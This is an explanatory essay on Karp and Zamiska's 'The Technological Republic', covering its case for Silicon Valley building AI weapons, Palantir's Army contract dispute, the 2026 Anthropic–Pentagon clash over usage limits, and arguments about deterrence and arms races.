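# "The Technological Republic" by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska: its argument and its critics

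## The book, its authors and its argument in outline

*The Technological Republic: Hard Power, Soft Belief, and the Future of the West* is a political treatise by Alexander C. Karp and Nicholas W. Zamiska, two executives of the American software company Palantir Technologies. Crown Currency published it in the United States on 18 February 2025, and The Bodley Head published a British edition that year. Its central claim is that the American software industry has a duty to help the state defend the country, above all by building military systems that run on artificial intelligence (AI). A 22-point summary of the book that Palantir posted on X in April 2026 drew 32 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

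Karp co-founded Palantir in 2003 and runs it. He had earlier earned a law degree at Stanford and a doctorate in social theory at Goethe University in Frankfurt. Kainoa Lowman notes in *Washington Monthly* that he once hoped for an academic career. Zamiska is a lawyer and former *Wall Street Journal* reporter who heads Palantir's corporate affairs. In the preface, Karp and Zamiska describe the company's work as the action and the book as the beginnings of the theory.

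Palantir sells software that combines many kinds of records and lets people who can't program search and query them. A soldier might use it to see the terrain, the weather, recent attacks and what is known about local leaders on one screen. Its customers include intelligence agencies, armed forces, police departments, the US immigration enforcement agency, and businesses that want to detect fraud or arrange supermarket shelves. Investors valued the company at nearly $300 billion when the book came out, according to Arena Magazine's *A Techno-Republic, if you can keep it*. A government that took the authors' advice would very likely buy more from their company. This is a good reason to check their stories about Palantir against other sources, though it doesn't refute their argument.

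The book uses a few terms from international relations. Hard power is the ability to get one's way by force or the threat of it. Soft power is the ability to get it by attraction and persuasion, as when other countries admire a nation's universities or films and want good relations with it. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect too much harm in return. That expectation depends on how much damage the defender could do and how likely the attacker thinks the defender is to do it, so a terrible weapon deters very little if nobody expects its owner to use it. The strategist Thomas Schelling expressed this idea in a line that the book uses as one of its epigraphs, "The power to hurt is bargaining power."

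The argument runs in seven steps:

1. The American state helped to build Silicon Valley, by funding research and buying military technology there from the 1940s onward.
2. The Valley then turned to consumers, and put its talent and money into advertising, shopping, social media and delivery apps.
3. It turned because its engineering elite, the founders and highly paid engineers, had lost belief in a national project, meaning a set of aims and values that a country pursues together.
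4. Military power now rests on software. The authors call this the software century, which Dessauer (2025), in *America’s Discontent with Democracy*, glosses as an era in which software will mostly decide who wins global conflicts.
5. Rivals, China above all, will build AI weapons whether or not American engineers take part, a case Karp had already made in an essay of 2023.
6. So the engineers owe the state their help.
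7. The state, for its part, must learn from the way software firms work.

The book takes these steps in a slightly different order. Part I, "The Software Century", covers the history, the turn to consumers and the new weapons. Part II, "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind", explains the loss of belief. Part III, "The Engineering Mindset", describes how Palantir and firms like it organise their people, and contains most of the seventh step. Part IV, "Rebuilding the Technological Republic", returns to what engineers, officials and the nation as a whole should do. The seventh step is the easiest to separate from the others, since someone who thinks engineers owe the state nothing could still want the Pentagon to buy better software.

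### What the state should learn from software firms

Karp and Zamiska credit Silicon Valley's success to a few habits. Its firms care more about results than appearances, give power to the people closest to a problem, and accept partial progress rather than debate principles endlessly. The authors think these habits could transform government too, and that governments need them to survive, because voters forgive many sins in their leaders but not a lasting failure to deliver goods and services that technology makes possible. Part III illustrates the habits with examples from well outside software.

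The book's first analogy is a honeybee swarm. When a colony splits, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and hang in a cluster while scouts look for a new home. Each scout that finds a promising hole returns and dances, and the angle and length of the dance indicate where the hole is. Better sites get longer dances, which draw more scouts to inspect them, until almost all the dancers favour one site and the swarm flies there without any bee giving orders. The book uses the example of the Eck swarm, which the zoologist Martin Lindauer followed in Munich after the Second World War, and also discusses flocks of starlings. Robbins explains in *The Technological Republic (Review)* that the animals at the edge guide the whole group. In a company, the engineers who sit with the customer play that role. The analogy is imperfect because scout bees all want the same thing, whereas employees may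 have budgets or promotions to protect.

Karp and Zamiska draw their lesson about rank from improvisational theatre. Palantir gave new employees a copy of *Impro* (1979), in which the director Keith Johnstone treats status as something people perform from moment to moment, through posture, voice and eye contact. An actor can learn to raise or lower it at will. Karp and Zamiska want staff to see rank in the same way, as a tool for getting work done. They concede that every organisation elevates some people over others. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes for Econlib, they write that firms differ in how fast they can dismantle their hierarchies and how much of their staff's energy goes into maintaining them.

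Karp and Zamiska also conclude that good engineering needs people who resist both conformity and obedience to authority, drawing on experiments by Solomon Asch and Stanley Milgram. In Asch's experiment, from the 1950s, one real participant sat with a group of accomplices, and each person said aloud which of three lines matched another in length. People who did this alone almost never made a mistake. But on 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Participants went along with them on roughly a third of those rounds, and about three quarters did so at least once. Conformity fell sharply when even one accomplice gave the right answer. This is a fair use of Asch, though participants also gave the right answer on most of the rounds where the group was wrong.

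The last example comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who borrowed from the Greek poet Archilochus a contrast between the fox, which knows many things, and the hedgehog, which knows one big thing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later tested this by collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He found that the foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds, predicted better than the hedgehogs, who fitted events to one grand theory. Karp and Zamiska think engineers are foxes by training, because a program either runs or it doesn't. They add a habit from the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno, who asked why a failure had happened, then asked "why?" of each answer, about five times in all, until he found a cause in the system rather than a person to blame. Barthold (2025), in *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future*, jokes that Karp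 and Zamiska may run Palantir like foxes, "but they write like hedgehogs", since their own book rests on two very large claims.

Part IV applies this argument to leaders, who Karp and Zamiska think should have a personal stake in the results. They cite a chart in which companies led by their founders earned more for shareholders than other companies did between 1990 and 2014. This is weak evidence for their case, because boards tend to remove founders who do badly, so those who remain may look better than founders in general, and because a government department has no shares to give its managers. The authors also argue for paying public officials more and being more patient with their lapses. Their example is Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the American nuclear navy and took gifts from a contractor. A footnote suggests a "technological peace corps". These proposals are the closest the book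 comes to a programme for reforming the state.

### The Army's software in Afghanistan

The chapter "Building a Better Rifle" shows the engineering mindset applied to the work of the state. In the book's account, soldiers in Afghanistan in 2011 needed to find roadside bombs, and the Army's own intelligence system did not help them. Palantir sent engineers to Kandahar. Its software became popular, especially in the Special Forces, because it let analysts search across many databases before a mission. But the Army's buyers in Washington kept refusing it and stayed with a system from the big defence contractors. Silicon Valley's favourite company at the time was Zynga, which made a farming game.

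Much of this holds up. The fullest outside check is *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement* (Brill, 2017). Brill, a journalist, read the court file and interviewed people on both sides. He discloses a friendship with David Boies, whose law firm represented Palantir. The Army's system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, had cost nearly $6 billion over 16 years. It crashed often, and soldiers left it unplugged under their desks. In 2009 a Special Forces unit in Iraq bought Palantir licences out of its own budget, for less than $100,000 by Palantir's account, and dozens of units followed. Over four years, commanders in the field sent the Pentagon 28 urgent requests for the software.

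In 2012, Army testers drafted a report on Palantir's software. They found that 96% of users called it effective and easy to use, and they recommended installing more of it. Someone then ordered the copies destroyed, and the Army issued a new version without the praise or the recommendation.

In late 2015 the Army asked for bids to develop the next version of its system, on terms that shut Palantir out. Palantir protested under a 1994 law that requires agencies to buy commercial products where practicable. It lost before the government's auditors in May 2016 but won in the Court of Federal Claims that October. The judge called the Army's conduct "arbitrary and capricious" and stopped the bidding. An appeals court upheld the injunction in 2018, according to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). The Army chose Palantir over Raytheon in 2019, in an award worth perhaps more than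 $800 million over a decade, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*.

Still, the courts ruled more narrowly than a reader of the book might suppose. They held that the Army had not properly investigated whether commercial software could meet its needs, but they did not hold that Palantir's was better, and the trial judge declined to find bad faith. GAO, the auditing office that had rejected the first protest, noted that Palantir did not claim that a commercial product could meet all of the Army's needs. The company wanted the Army to buy a commercial platform first and pay for the remaining work separately. Analyses by the Army and the research organisation MITRE had recommended a "hybrid" approach, according to Federal News Network. The Army also complained that Palantir's salesmen were soliciting the requests from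 the field, and Brill concedes that this was often true. The evidence that the software saved lives is testimony from soldiers and officers. There is a lot of it, and some is vivid, but nobody seems to have compared casualties in units with and without the software.

The story supports the seventh step of the argument rather well, because the people at the edge knew what worked and those at the centre had no good way of hearing them. It gives less support to the third step, the engineers' loss of belief. Brill reports that software companies outside Washington stayed away from Pentagon contracts because they didn't think the process was worth the trouble, an ordinary commercial reason. Even Arena Magazine's admiring reviewer asks who can blame technologists for choosing social media if a company has to fight like this to help soldiers.

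### Is it more than management advice?

Several critics think Part III belongs in a different book. Lowman, in Washington Monthly, calls its 56 pages on corporate culture a "non sequitur". Flat hierarchies, listening to front-line workers and learning from mistakes are standard advice in business paperbacks, and they are not specific to software. Ohno's questions come from car manufacturing, and Robert Noyce was running Intel without executive suites or reserved parking half a century before the book appeared.

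Old advice can still be good, and the Army would clearly have benefited from some. The more serious problem is getting a government to adopt it. A start-up can let a front-line engineer spend money on a hunch. The Pentagon spends taxpayers' money under rules that Congress and the department wrote to stop officials from favouring their friends, and about 207,000 people worked in its buying system when Brill described it. The authors don't really say which rules should go or what would then guard against corruption. Tanner Greer, writing as scholarstage in *Book Notes*, objects that they never explain how elected officials or civil servants would acquire Silicon Valley's expertise, and Kling asks in Econlib what they would recommend to a public official.

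The state also has examples of its own to copy. Kirkus Reviews faults Karp and Zamiska for neglecting DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which has long made good use of people from the technology industry. Brill describes how the Pentagon got thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to Afghanistan within 18 months, on budget, by working outside its usual process. In 2015 the department also set up the Defense Innovation Unit to speed purchases from start-ups, though Dessauer considers such efforts too small to make much difference. A reformer would probably learn more from these cases than from the book's example of bees, though they don't show that the authors are wrong about the culture of government.

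### Reception

The book topped the *New York Times* bestseller list soon after publication, according to Stanford Law School's *In Print*, but reviewers have disagreed about it. Arena Magazine called it "excellent" and preferred the chapters on engineering culture. Quillette (2025) called it "a searching indictment" of a culture in retreat from history, and Rosado's review for the conservative Kirk Center, also titled *The Technological Republic*, found the case convincing enough to force a reckoning. Robbins, a literary scholar, agreed with most of the conclusions but asked who was to blame for the decline and what part humanities teachers would have in the recovery. Others on the right were less enthusiastic. The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025) doubted that technology tycoons' plans would be good for the nation. Lowman saw no earnest attempt to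 persuade the liberals the book addresses, only "red meat for the right". Barthold wrote that it "never should have seen the light of day". Greer, who shares the authors' wish for an engineering elite loyal to the nation, called it "by far the most disappointing" book of the year.

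## Does Silicon Valley owe the state its help?

Karp and Zamiska base the duty to help the state on history that they think Silicon Valley has forgotten. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office. Roosevelt called the use of science in the war a "unique experiment" and saw no reason why its lessons could not be used in peacetime. Over the following decades the federal government funded work on drugs, rockets, satellites and the forerunners of AI.

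Much of this happened in the Valley itself. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, whose semiconductor division was in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s. For a time, factories in Santa Clara County built all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Lockheed, Westinghouse and other contractors employed thousands of people there to make weapons into the 1990s. The military also funded research. The Air Force supported the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider while he wrote "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), in which he imagined people and computers thinking together. Two years later he joined what is now DARPA, which later developed forerunners of the internet and GPS.

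According to Karp and Zamiska, Silicon Valley then turned to consumers, and a generation of founders raised huge sums to build photo-sharing and food delivery apps. Robbins highlights the book's story of eToys, an online toy shop that reached a valuation of $10 billion in 1999 and went bankrupt in 2001, after its shares had fallen from $84 to nine cents. Karp and Zamiska think the founders were mostly fixing annoyances in their own lives, such as hailing taxis. They also suspect that coders preferred building apps partly because they would never have to defend military work to friends.

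Karp and Zamiska cite three well-known refusals as evidence that engineers had turned against military work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2019 Microsoft employees protested against a $479 million contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets, and wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons". OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses of its models until January 2024.

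*The Technological Republic* argues that Silicon Valley has an "affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". In its strongest form, the argument is that taxpayers funded the young industry's research and provided many of its first customers, and that the industry grew rich under the protection of armed forces in which few of its engineers have served. It also rests on the claim that the country's defence now depends on a skill few people have, and that those who have it use much of it for advertising.

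### Did the Valley leave?

Silicon Valley only partly left defense work, and it had started returning before the book appeared. *The Technological Republic* itself describes weapons factories operating there into the 1990s, well after Apple had made personal computers a consumer product. The missile builders and the computer hobbyists were largely different people at different firms, so the growth of consumer computing doesn't mean that the missile builders left defense work.

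The turn to civilian customers also began earlier than a reader of the book might guess. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor division before co-founding Intel, avoided most military research contracts and estimated that such contracts never paid for more than 4% of the division's research budget. The state mattered to such firms mainly as a buyer. According to the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry, the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American firms produced in 1962, but only 37% by 1968. The civilian market had outgrown the military one. This fits badly with the idea that a loss of belief drove the change.

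In the London Review of Books, the scholar Laleh Khalili sets the book against a much longer history of military contracting. The Army's Ordnance Department was buying guns from private firms in the nineteenth century, and its armouries helped to develop manufacture with interchangeable parts, as the historian Merritt Roe Smith has shown. DuPont began in 1802 as a gunpowder maker. The historian Benjamin Cooling found kickbacks, cost overruns and favoured contractors in the Navy's dealings with steel companies before the First World War. Henry Stimson, Roosevelt's secretary of war, thought that a capitalist country preparing for war had to let business make money out of it. This history does not refute Karp and Zamiska's account of the 1950s, but it makes the period look more like one profitable stretch in a long commercial relationship than a time of shared purpose that later engineers betrayed.

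Khalili also thinks that Silicon Valley is pursuing the Pentagon, although the usual account has the Pentagon pursuing a reluctant Valley. In 2023 the Pentagon spent 55% of its appropriations on outside firms, and Valley companies want a share. SpaceX, like Palantir, went to court over military contracts. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the Valley's biggest venture capital firms, publishes a guide to Pentagon contracting for start-ups and has funded Anduril, a military drone maker co-founded by a Palantir alumnus. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, joined the Pentagon's innovation board in 2016, two years before the Maven protest.

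Even the refusals of military work are weaker evidence than they seem. Microsoft kept its contract to make headsets for the Army, and OpenAI dropped its ban on military use a year before the book came out. Only Google gave up its contract, which was for the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Palantir later became a main supplier of the project's software.

By 2025 all the companies in question had moved toward the military:

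- **Google** removed the promise not to build AI for weapons from its published AI principles in February 2025.
- **OpenAI** announced work with Anduril on defence against drones in December 2024, and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025.
- **Meta** opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, and later joined Anduril to build headsets for soldiers.
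- **Anthropic**, which makes the Claude models, had intelligence and defence agencies among its users from 2024. It signed its own Pentagon agreement, also for up to $200 million, in July 2025.

Karp and Zamiska could fairly answer that being willing to take contracts isn't the same as changing priorities. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and a $200 million contract is about 0.06 percent of that. Their complaint still has force if it is about where most of the Valley's talent goes. But they also wrote that it was unclear whether the companies building large language models would allow military use, and that doubt was already becoming outdated when they signed their preface in November 2024.

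### What does public money oblige anyone to do?

Even if Karp and Zamiska have the history exactly right, it doesn't automatically follow that Silicon Valley owes the state a debt. The Navy paid Lockheed for missiles and got them, so it has no further claim on Lockheed, still less on a different company that opens in the same county fifty years later. The argument works better for things the industry got free or cheaply, such as publicly funded research and the early internet. *Our Straussian Techocracy*, in the magazine Liberties, instead describes a tacit bargain in which the rest of the country left some clever eccentrics in Silicon Valley alone and got extraordinary new technologies in return. On that view, the Valley has been meeting its obligation to the country all along by producing those technologies.

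It is also unclear why Silicon Valley should owe this debt to the military. Roosevelt wrote to Bush about using wartime methods in peacetime, for purposes that included public health and national welfare, and Bush had to get physicists back to civilian work. His reply, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), recommended public funding for basic research in medicine and industry as well as defence. Karp and Zamiska partly accept this. They list medical breakthroughs and education reform, along with military advances, among the things that had to wait while the Valley built apps. An engineer who accepts their history could therefore repay the public by working on vaccines.

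Another possible conclusion is that the public should own more of what it paid for. Khalili quotes the journalist I. F. Stone, who described firms that grew rich on public funding as "collective property but under private control". Someone who agreed with Stone might want lower prices, public stakes in companies or higher taxes on them. Karp and Zamiska use much the same facts to argue that the companies should build weapons for the state, which would give the companies more public money.

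Karp and Zamiska's second argument is about fairness and depends less on the past. They write that engineers enjoy the American security umbrella but "are responsible for none of its costs". In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a similar principle, that people who benefit from a joint effort owe a share of the work. In the best-known reply, from 1974, Robert Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns broadcasting music and stories for a day. Nozick thought that a resident who has enjoyed listening from the window hasn't agreed to give up a day, and that the others have no right to demand one.

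National defence is harder to refuse than a neighbour's music, and much more important, so Hart's side is probably right here. But the duty then falls on everyone the armed forces protect, not just engineers, and people ordinarily meet it by paying taxes, as engineers do. To show that engineers also have a duty to build AI weapons, Karp and Zamiska need to add that engineers can do something vital that others can't, much as a doctor on a plane has a duty to a sick passenger that the other travellers lack.

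This is the best version of Karp and Zamiska's case, and it doesn't rely on the history. The doctor's duty depends on whether the passenger is really ill and whether the treatment will help, not on who paid for medical school. The equivalent questions for Silicon Valley are whether the country needs AI weapons and whether building them would make it safer.

Robbins, who agrees with most of the book, raises a more practical difficulty. She quotes Adam Smith's remark in *The Wealth of Nations* that a merchant "is not necessarily the citizen of any particular country" and will move his capital elsewhere over a small annoyance. If so, founders who ignored the nation were behaving as profit-seekers usually do. Smith also thought that merchants could become excellent improvers of the land once they wanted to be country gentlemen. Robbins infers that culture has to supply the incentive, so telling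 companies they owe a debt is unlikely to be enough on its own.

### May a company set conditions?

Karp and Zamiska write mostly about engineers who will not help the state. They say less about a company that wants to help but sets limits on that help, the issue in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

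Anthropic had been willing to work with the military. It had gained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it made models for national security users, called Claude Gov. The terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

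Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave several kinds of reasons. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. He also said lawmakers had not written the law with AI surveillance in mind, so a use could be lawful and still do what the law ought to prevent. The company also appealed to its deeply held values. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

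On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert a system. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, military or not.

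Two courts have since disagreed about the result. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and based its case on a loss of trust. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security just before he treated it as a danger. But she noted that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

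In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that overly constrained models might shut down mid-operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had stressed how unpredictable such models are, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

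On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

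Neither court had to decide whether a company ought to set such conditions. The main argument against doing so concerns democracy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, told the appeals court that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Khalili, no ally of AFPI, describes a similar danger. Companies increasingly sell software by subscription, which lets them switch it off, and she cites Elon Musk briefly cutting Ukraine's access to his Starlink satellites.

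Torenberg (2026) gives a more colourful version of the argument in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay published by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in defence companies. Torenberg imagines that a private firm, McBombalds, has built the atomic bomb in 1945. The firm will sell President Truman two bombs, but only with a kill switch that disarms them over cities, and it keeps its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg argues that, whatever one thinks of Hiroshima, it would be strange to trust the firm's board over the elected government.

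The analogy shows why a private monopoly on a decisive weapon would be frightening, but it fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov existed only on paper, since it had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon was using the model. And McBombalds was the only seller, whereas Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. A condition that would be close to a veto over policy if it came from the only seller is just an inconvenience to a buyer who can go elsewhere. Katsas's worry remains that a company could build its views into the next version of a model, where a buyer would struggle to find them. That is a real problem with any opaque model, including those from companies that accept whatever terms the Pentagon sets.

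Anthropic's argument from reliability seems the easiest to defend, because a maker often knows better than the customer how its product fails. The argument from values is more vulnerable to the democratic objection. Still, refusing to sell something for one purpose is different from deciding how a country fights, as long as the country can buy from someone else.

Karp and Zamiska's principles don't settle the dispute in the Pentagon's favour either. They define the West partly by its protection of individual rights against the state, and a limit on domestic surveillance serves roughly that purpose. They also write that people who build powerful technology "have a responsibility to expose and defend their views". Amodei did so in a long essay and a newspaper interview, and the government then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason not to trust it.

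### The seller's interest

Khalili charges that the book "effectively serves as a sales brochure" for Palantir. Robbins, who is far friendlier to the book, also thinks it builds toward the conclusion that Palantir is the answer to the world's problems. The company's history makes the charge somewhat more plausible. Its early money came from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, and it has since won government contracts such as one for a £330 million data platform for England's National Health Service.

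Government work now brings in about half of Palantir's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $2.313 billion, of which $1.168 billion came from commercial customers, according to a Chinese report on its earnings call (金融界, *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). That leaves roughly $1.145 billion, or 49.5%, from governments, compared with about 54% a year earlier, as the report's growth rates imply. In the United States, commercial revenue passed government revenue for the first time (Dina, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, 2026). Palantir is coming to depend on the state for a smaller share of its revenue, though its government revenue still grew by about 80% in the year.

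In their preface, Karp and Zamiska concede that mixing business with national purpose "makes many uneasy" but reply that "purity comes at a cost". They argue that if companies with something to sell kept out of debates about defence, those debates would lack the people who know the technology best. They also present Palantir's work and their political theory as parts of one enterprise, so they see no conflict between the company's interest and the country's.

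Karp's commercial interest in the book's claims doesn't make them false, and anyone can check what it says about Fairchild, or about what engineers owe, without trusting him. Karp and Zamiska also urge other companies to enter Palantir's market, which counts slightly against the view that the book is a brochure for Palantir. But Khalili notes that Palantir sells start-ups the means to build military software on its platforms, so more entrants could also mean more customers.

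Palantir's interest as a seller matters more for what the book leaves out than for what it argues. Palantir and the country may both gain when the Army buys good software, but their interests conflict over price and over how easily the Army can later switch to a rival. Karp and Zamiska say much more about officials who refuse to buy than about those who pay too much or become dependent on one supplier. They also say little about the state hiring engineers and writing more of its own software, which would be another way to bring technical talent back into public service.

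## Should democracies race to build AI weapons?

Engineers can have a duty to build AI weapons only if the country needs them. Karp first argued that it does in a July 2023 *New York Times* essay, "Our Oppenheimer Moment". An open letter that spring, signed by more than 33,000 people, had asked AI developers to pause work on more advanced models for six months. Karp (2023) compared the choice of whether to pause with the one faced by J. Robert Oppenheimer and the other physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

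Karp wrote that even the people who build large language models don't clearly understand how they work, and that worries about them were "not unjustified". He asked for technical safeguards and regulation to limit how freely AI programs could connect themselves to power grids, defence and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. But he thought a halt was "misguided", because America's adversaries would not stop for "theatrical debates" about military technology. Fortune reported that Palantir reused the line about debates in its 22-point summary.

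The book excerpt that Karp and Zamiska published in The Free Press, an online magazine, in February 2025 is bolder and makes none of these concessions. It calls for "a new Manhattan Project". They write that the atomic age is ending, that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software, and that swarms of drones will soon be able to find and kill an enemy for a fraction of what conventional weapons cost. *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy* (Hartung, 2025) quotes the book's very ambitious aim for the project, which is that America and its allies should "retain exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield".

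### What the Pentagon spends

Karp and Zamiska say the United States is neglecting AI weapons. As evidence, they cite the Pentagon's request for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, which was 0.2% of a proposed defence budget of $886 billion.

The $1.8 billion figure is correct, but it does not cover all Pentagon spending on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2* gives the same figure, and Janes lists it as research and development money, separate from $1.4 billion for a network to link the services' sensors and commanders. The $886 billion covers all national defence, including work by other agencies. The Pentagon's own request was $842 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2024 Budget Request* (2023), but the share is about 0.2% either way.

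For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack, up from $13.4 billion for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). That is about 3.6% of its $1.5 trillion total request. The budget of one office that tests autonomous systems would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

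However, only $1 billion of that office's money was in the base budget (Breaking Defense, 2026), so nearly all of the increase depended on Congress passing extra funding. These categories also include a lot of hardware, so comparing 3.6% with 0.2% does not show an eighteenfold increase in AI spending. The Pentagon also requested $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", according to MeriTalk, but published no overall AI figure to update the one in the excerpt. Still, the complaint about neglect was much stronger when Karp and Zamiska made it than it is now.

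### Does deterrence now depend on software?

Karp thinks the atomic age is ending because the West is very unlikely to use a nuclear bomb, whereas its adversaries might. He said in an interview that this made the nuclear deterrent "actually less effective" (Fortune, 2024).

This argument has some merit. An American president probably wouldn't start a nuclear war over a blockade or a seized island, and adversaries know it, but a president could plausibly promise to send drones. The United States still needs to deter adversaries that might use nuclear weapons, though, and a drone swarm seems a poor substitute for a nuclear arsenal. Russia and NATO have also taken great care not to fight each other directly over Ukraine. AI weapons seem more likely to add to nuclear deterrence than to replace it.

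AI weapons may also deter by denial, which means persuading an attacker that the attack will fail. Strategists distinguish this from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards. Schelling's "power to hurt" is about punishment. Drones that could sink an invasion fleet would deter by denial, and this is probably the better argument for them, since it doesn't require anyone to believe a threat of terrible revenge.

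Karp's use of Schelling is selective too. The essay quotes his remark that coercive violence "has to be anticipated", then moves to the line about bargaining power. It omits the sentence between them in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where Schelling adds that the violence must also be "avoidable by accommodation". A threat gives an adversary a reason to comply only if complying will spare it. Schelling also co-wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), one of the founding books on arms control, because he thought enemies could share an interest in making war less likely.

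The excerpt's historical evidence is thin. Karp and Zamiska write that nearly a century has passed without a military conflict between great powers, and they partly credit American supremacy. But American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. Hartung thinks the world avoided nuclear war "as much thanks to luck as design". Because there has been only one Cold War, it is hard to know who is right.

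The war with Iran also does little to settle whether AI weapons deter war. US forces were using Maven, now Palantir's targeting system. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars* reports that Karp told CNBC in March 2026, two weeks into the fighting, that he had read America had "regained our deterrent capabilities". He added that adversaries were watching "an ability to fight that they don't have". That might make some of them more cautious. But deterrence is supposed to prevent wars, and success against a country without comparable software is weak evidence of how China would react.

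### When is building the best choice?

Karp infers that America must build AI weapons because its rivals will. A simple game shows what this inference depends on. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to build AI weapons or refrain. The scores below are invented for illustration. They are for the United States, and higher is better. China faces the same scores with the roles reversed. Only the score for building while China refrains changes.

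**If a lead would last**

| | China refrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US refrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **US builds** | 4 | 1 |

**If a lead would soon disappear**

| | China refrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US refrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **US builds** | 2 | 1 |

If a lead in AI weapons would last, the United States does better by building them whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China builds. China reasons the same way, so both build and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If a lead would soon disappear, building alone is worth only 2, because it costs money and prompts China to catch up. Building is then the better choice only if China builds too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a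 hare if they doubt the others.

In the stag hunt, the decision depends on the probability p that China builds. Building has an expected payoff of 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, and refraining has one of 3(1 − p), or 3 − 3p, so building is better when p is above one half.

Karp's claim that "they will proceed" implies that p is 1, so his conclusion follows in both tables. But in a stag hunt, China's choice depends on what it expects America to do. A crash American programme to gain exclusive control would give China a strong reason to proceed, and Karp's prediction would then come true partly because America had acted on it.

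How long a lead would last is therefore crucial. Hartung points out that advocates of an American nuclear monopoly made similar promises after 1945. The Soviet Union tested a bomb within four years, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. China has the money and engineers to compete in AI, and software is easier to copy than a uranium plant. But even a short lead could matter a great deal if a war over Taiwan began during it.

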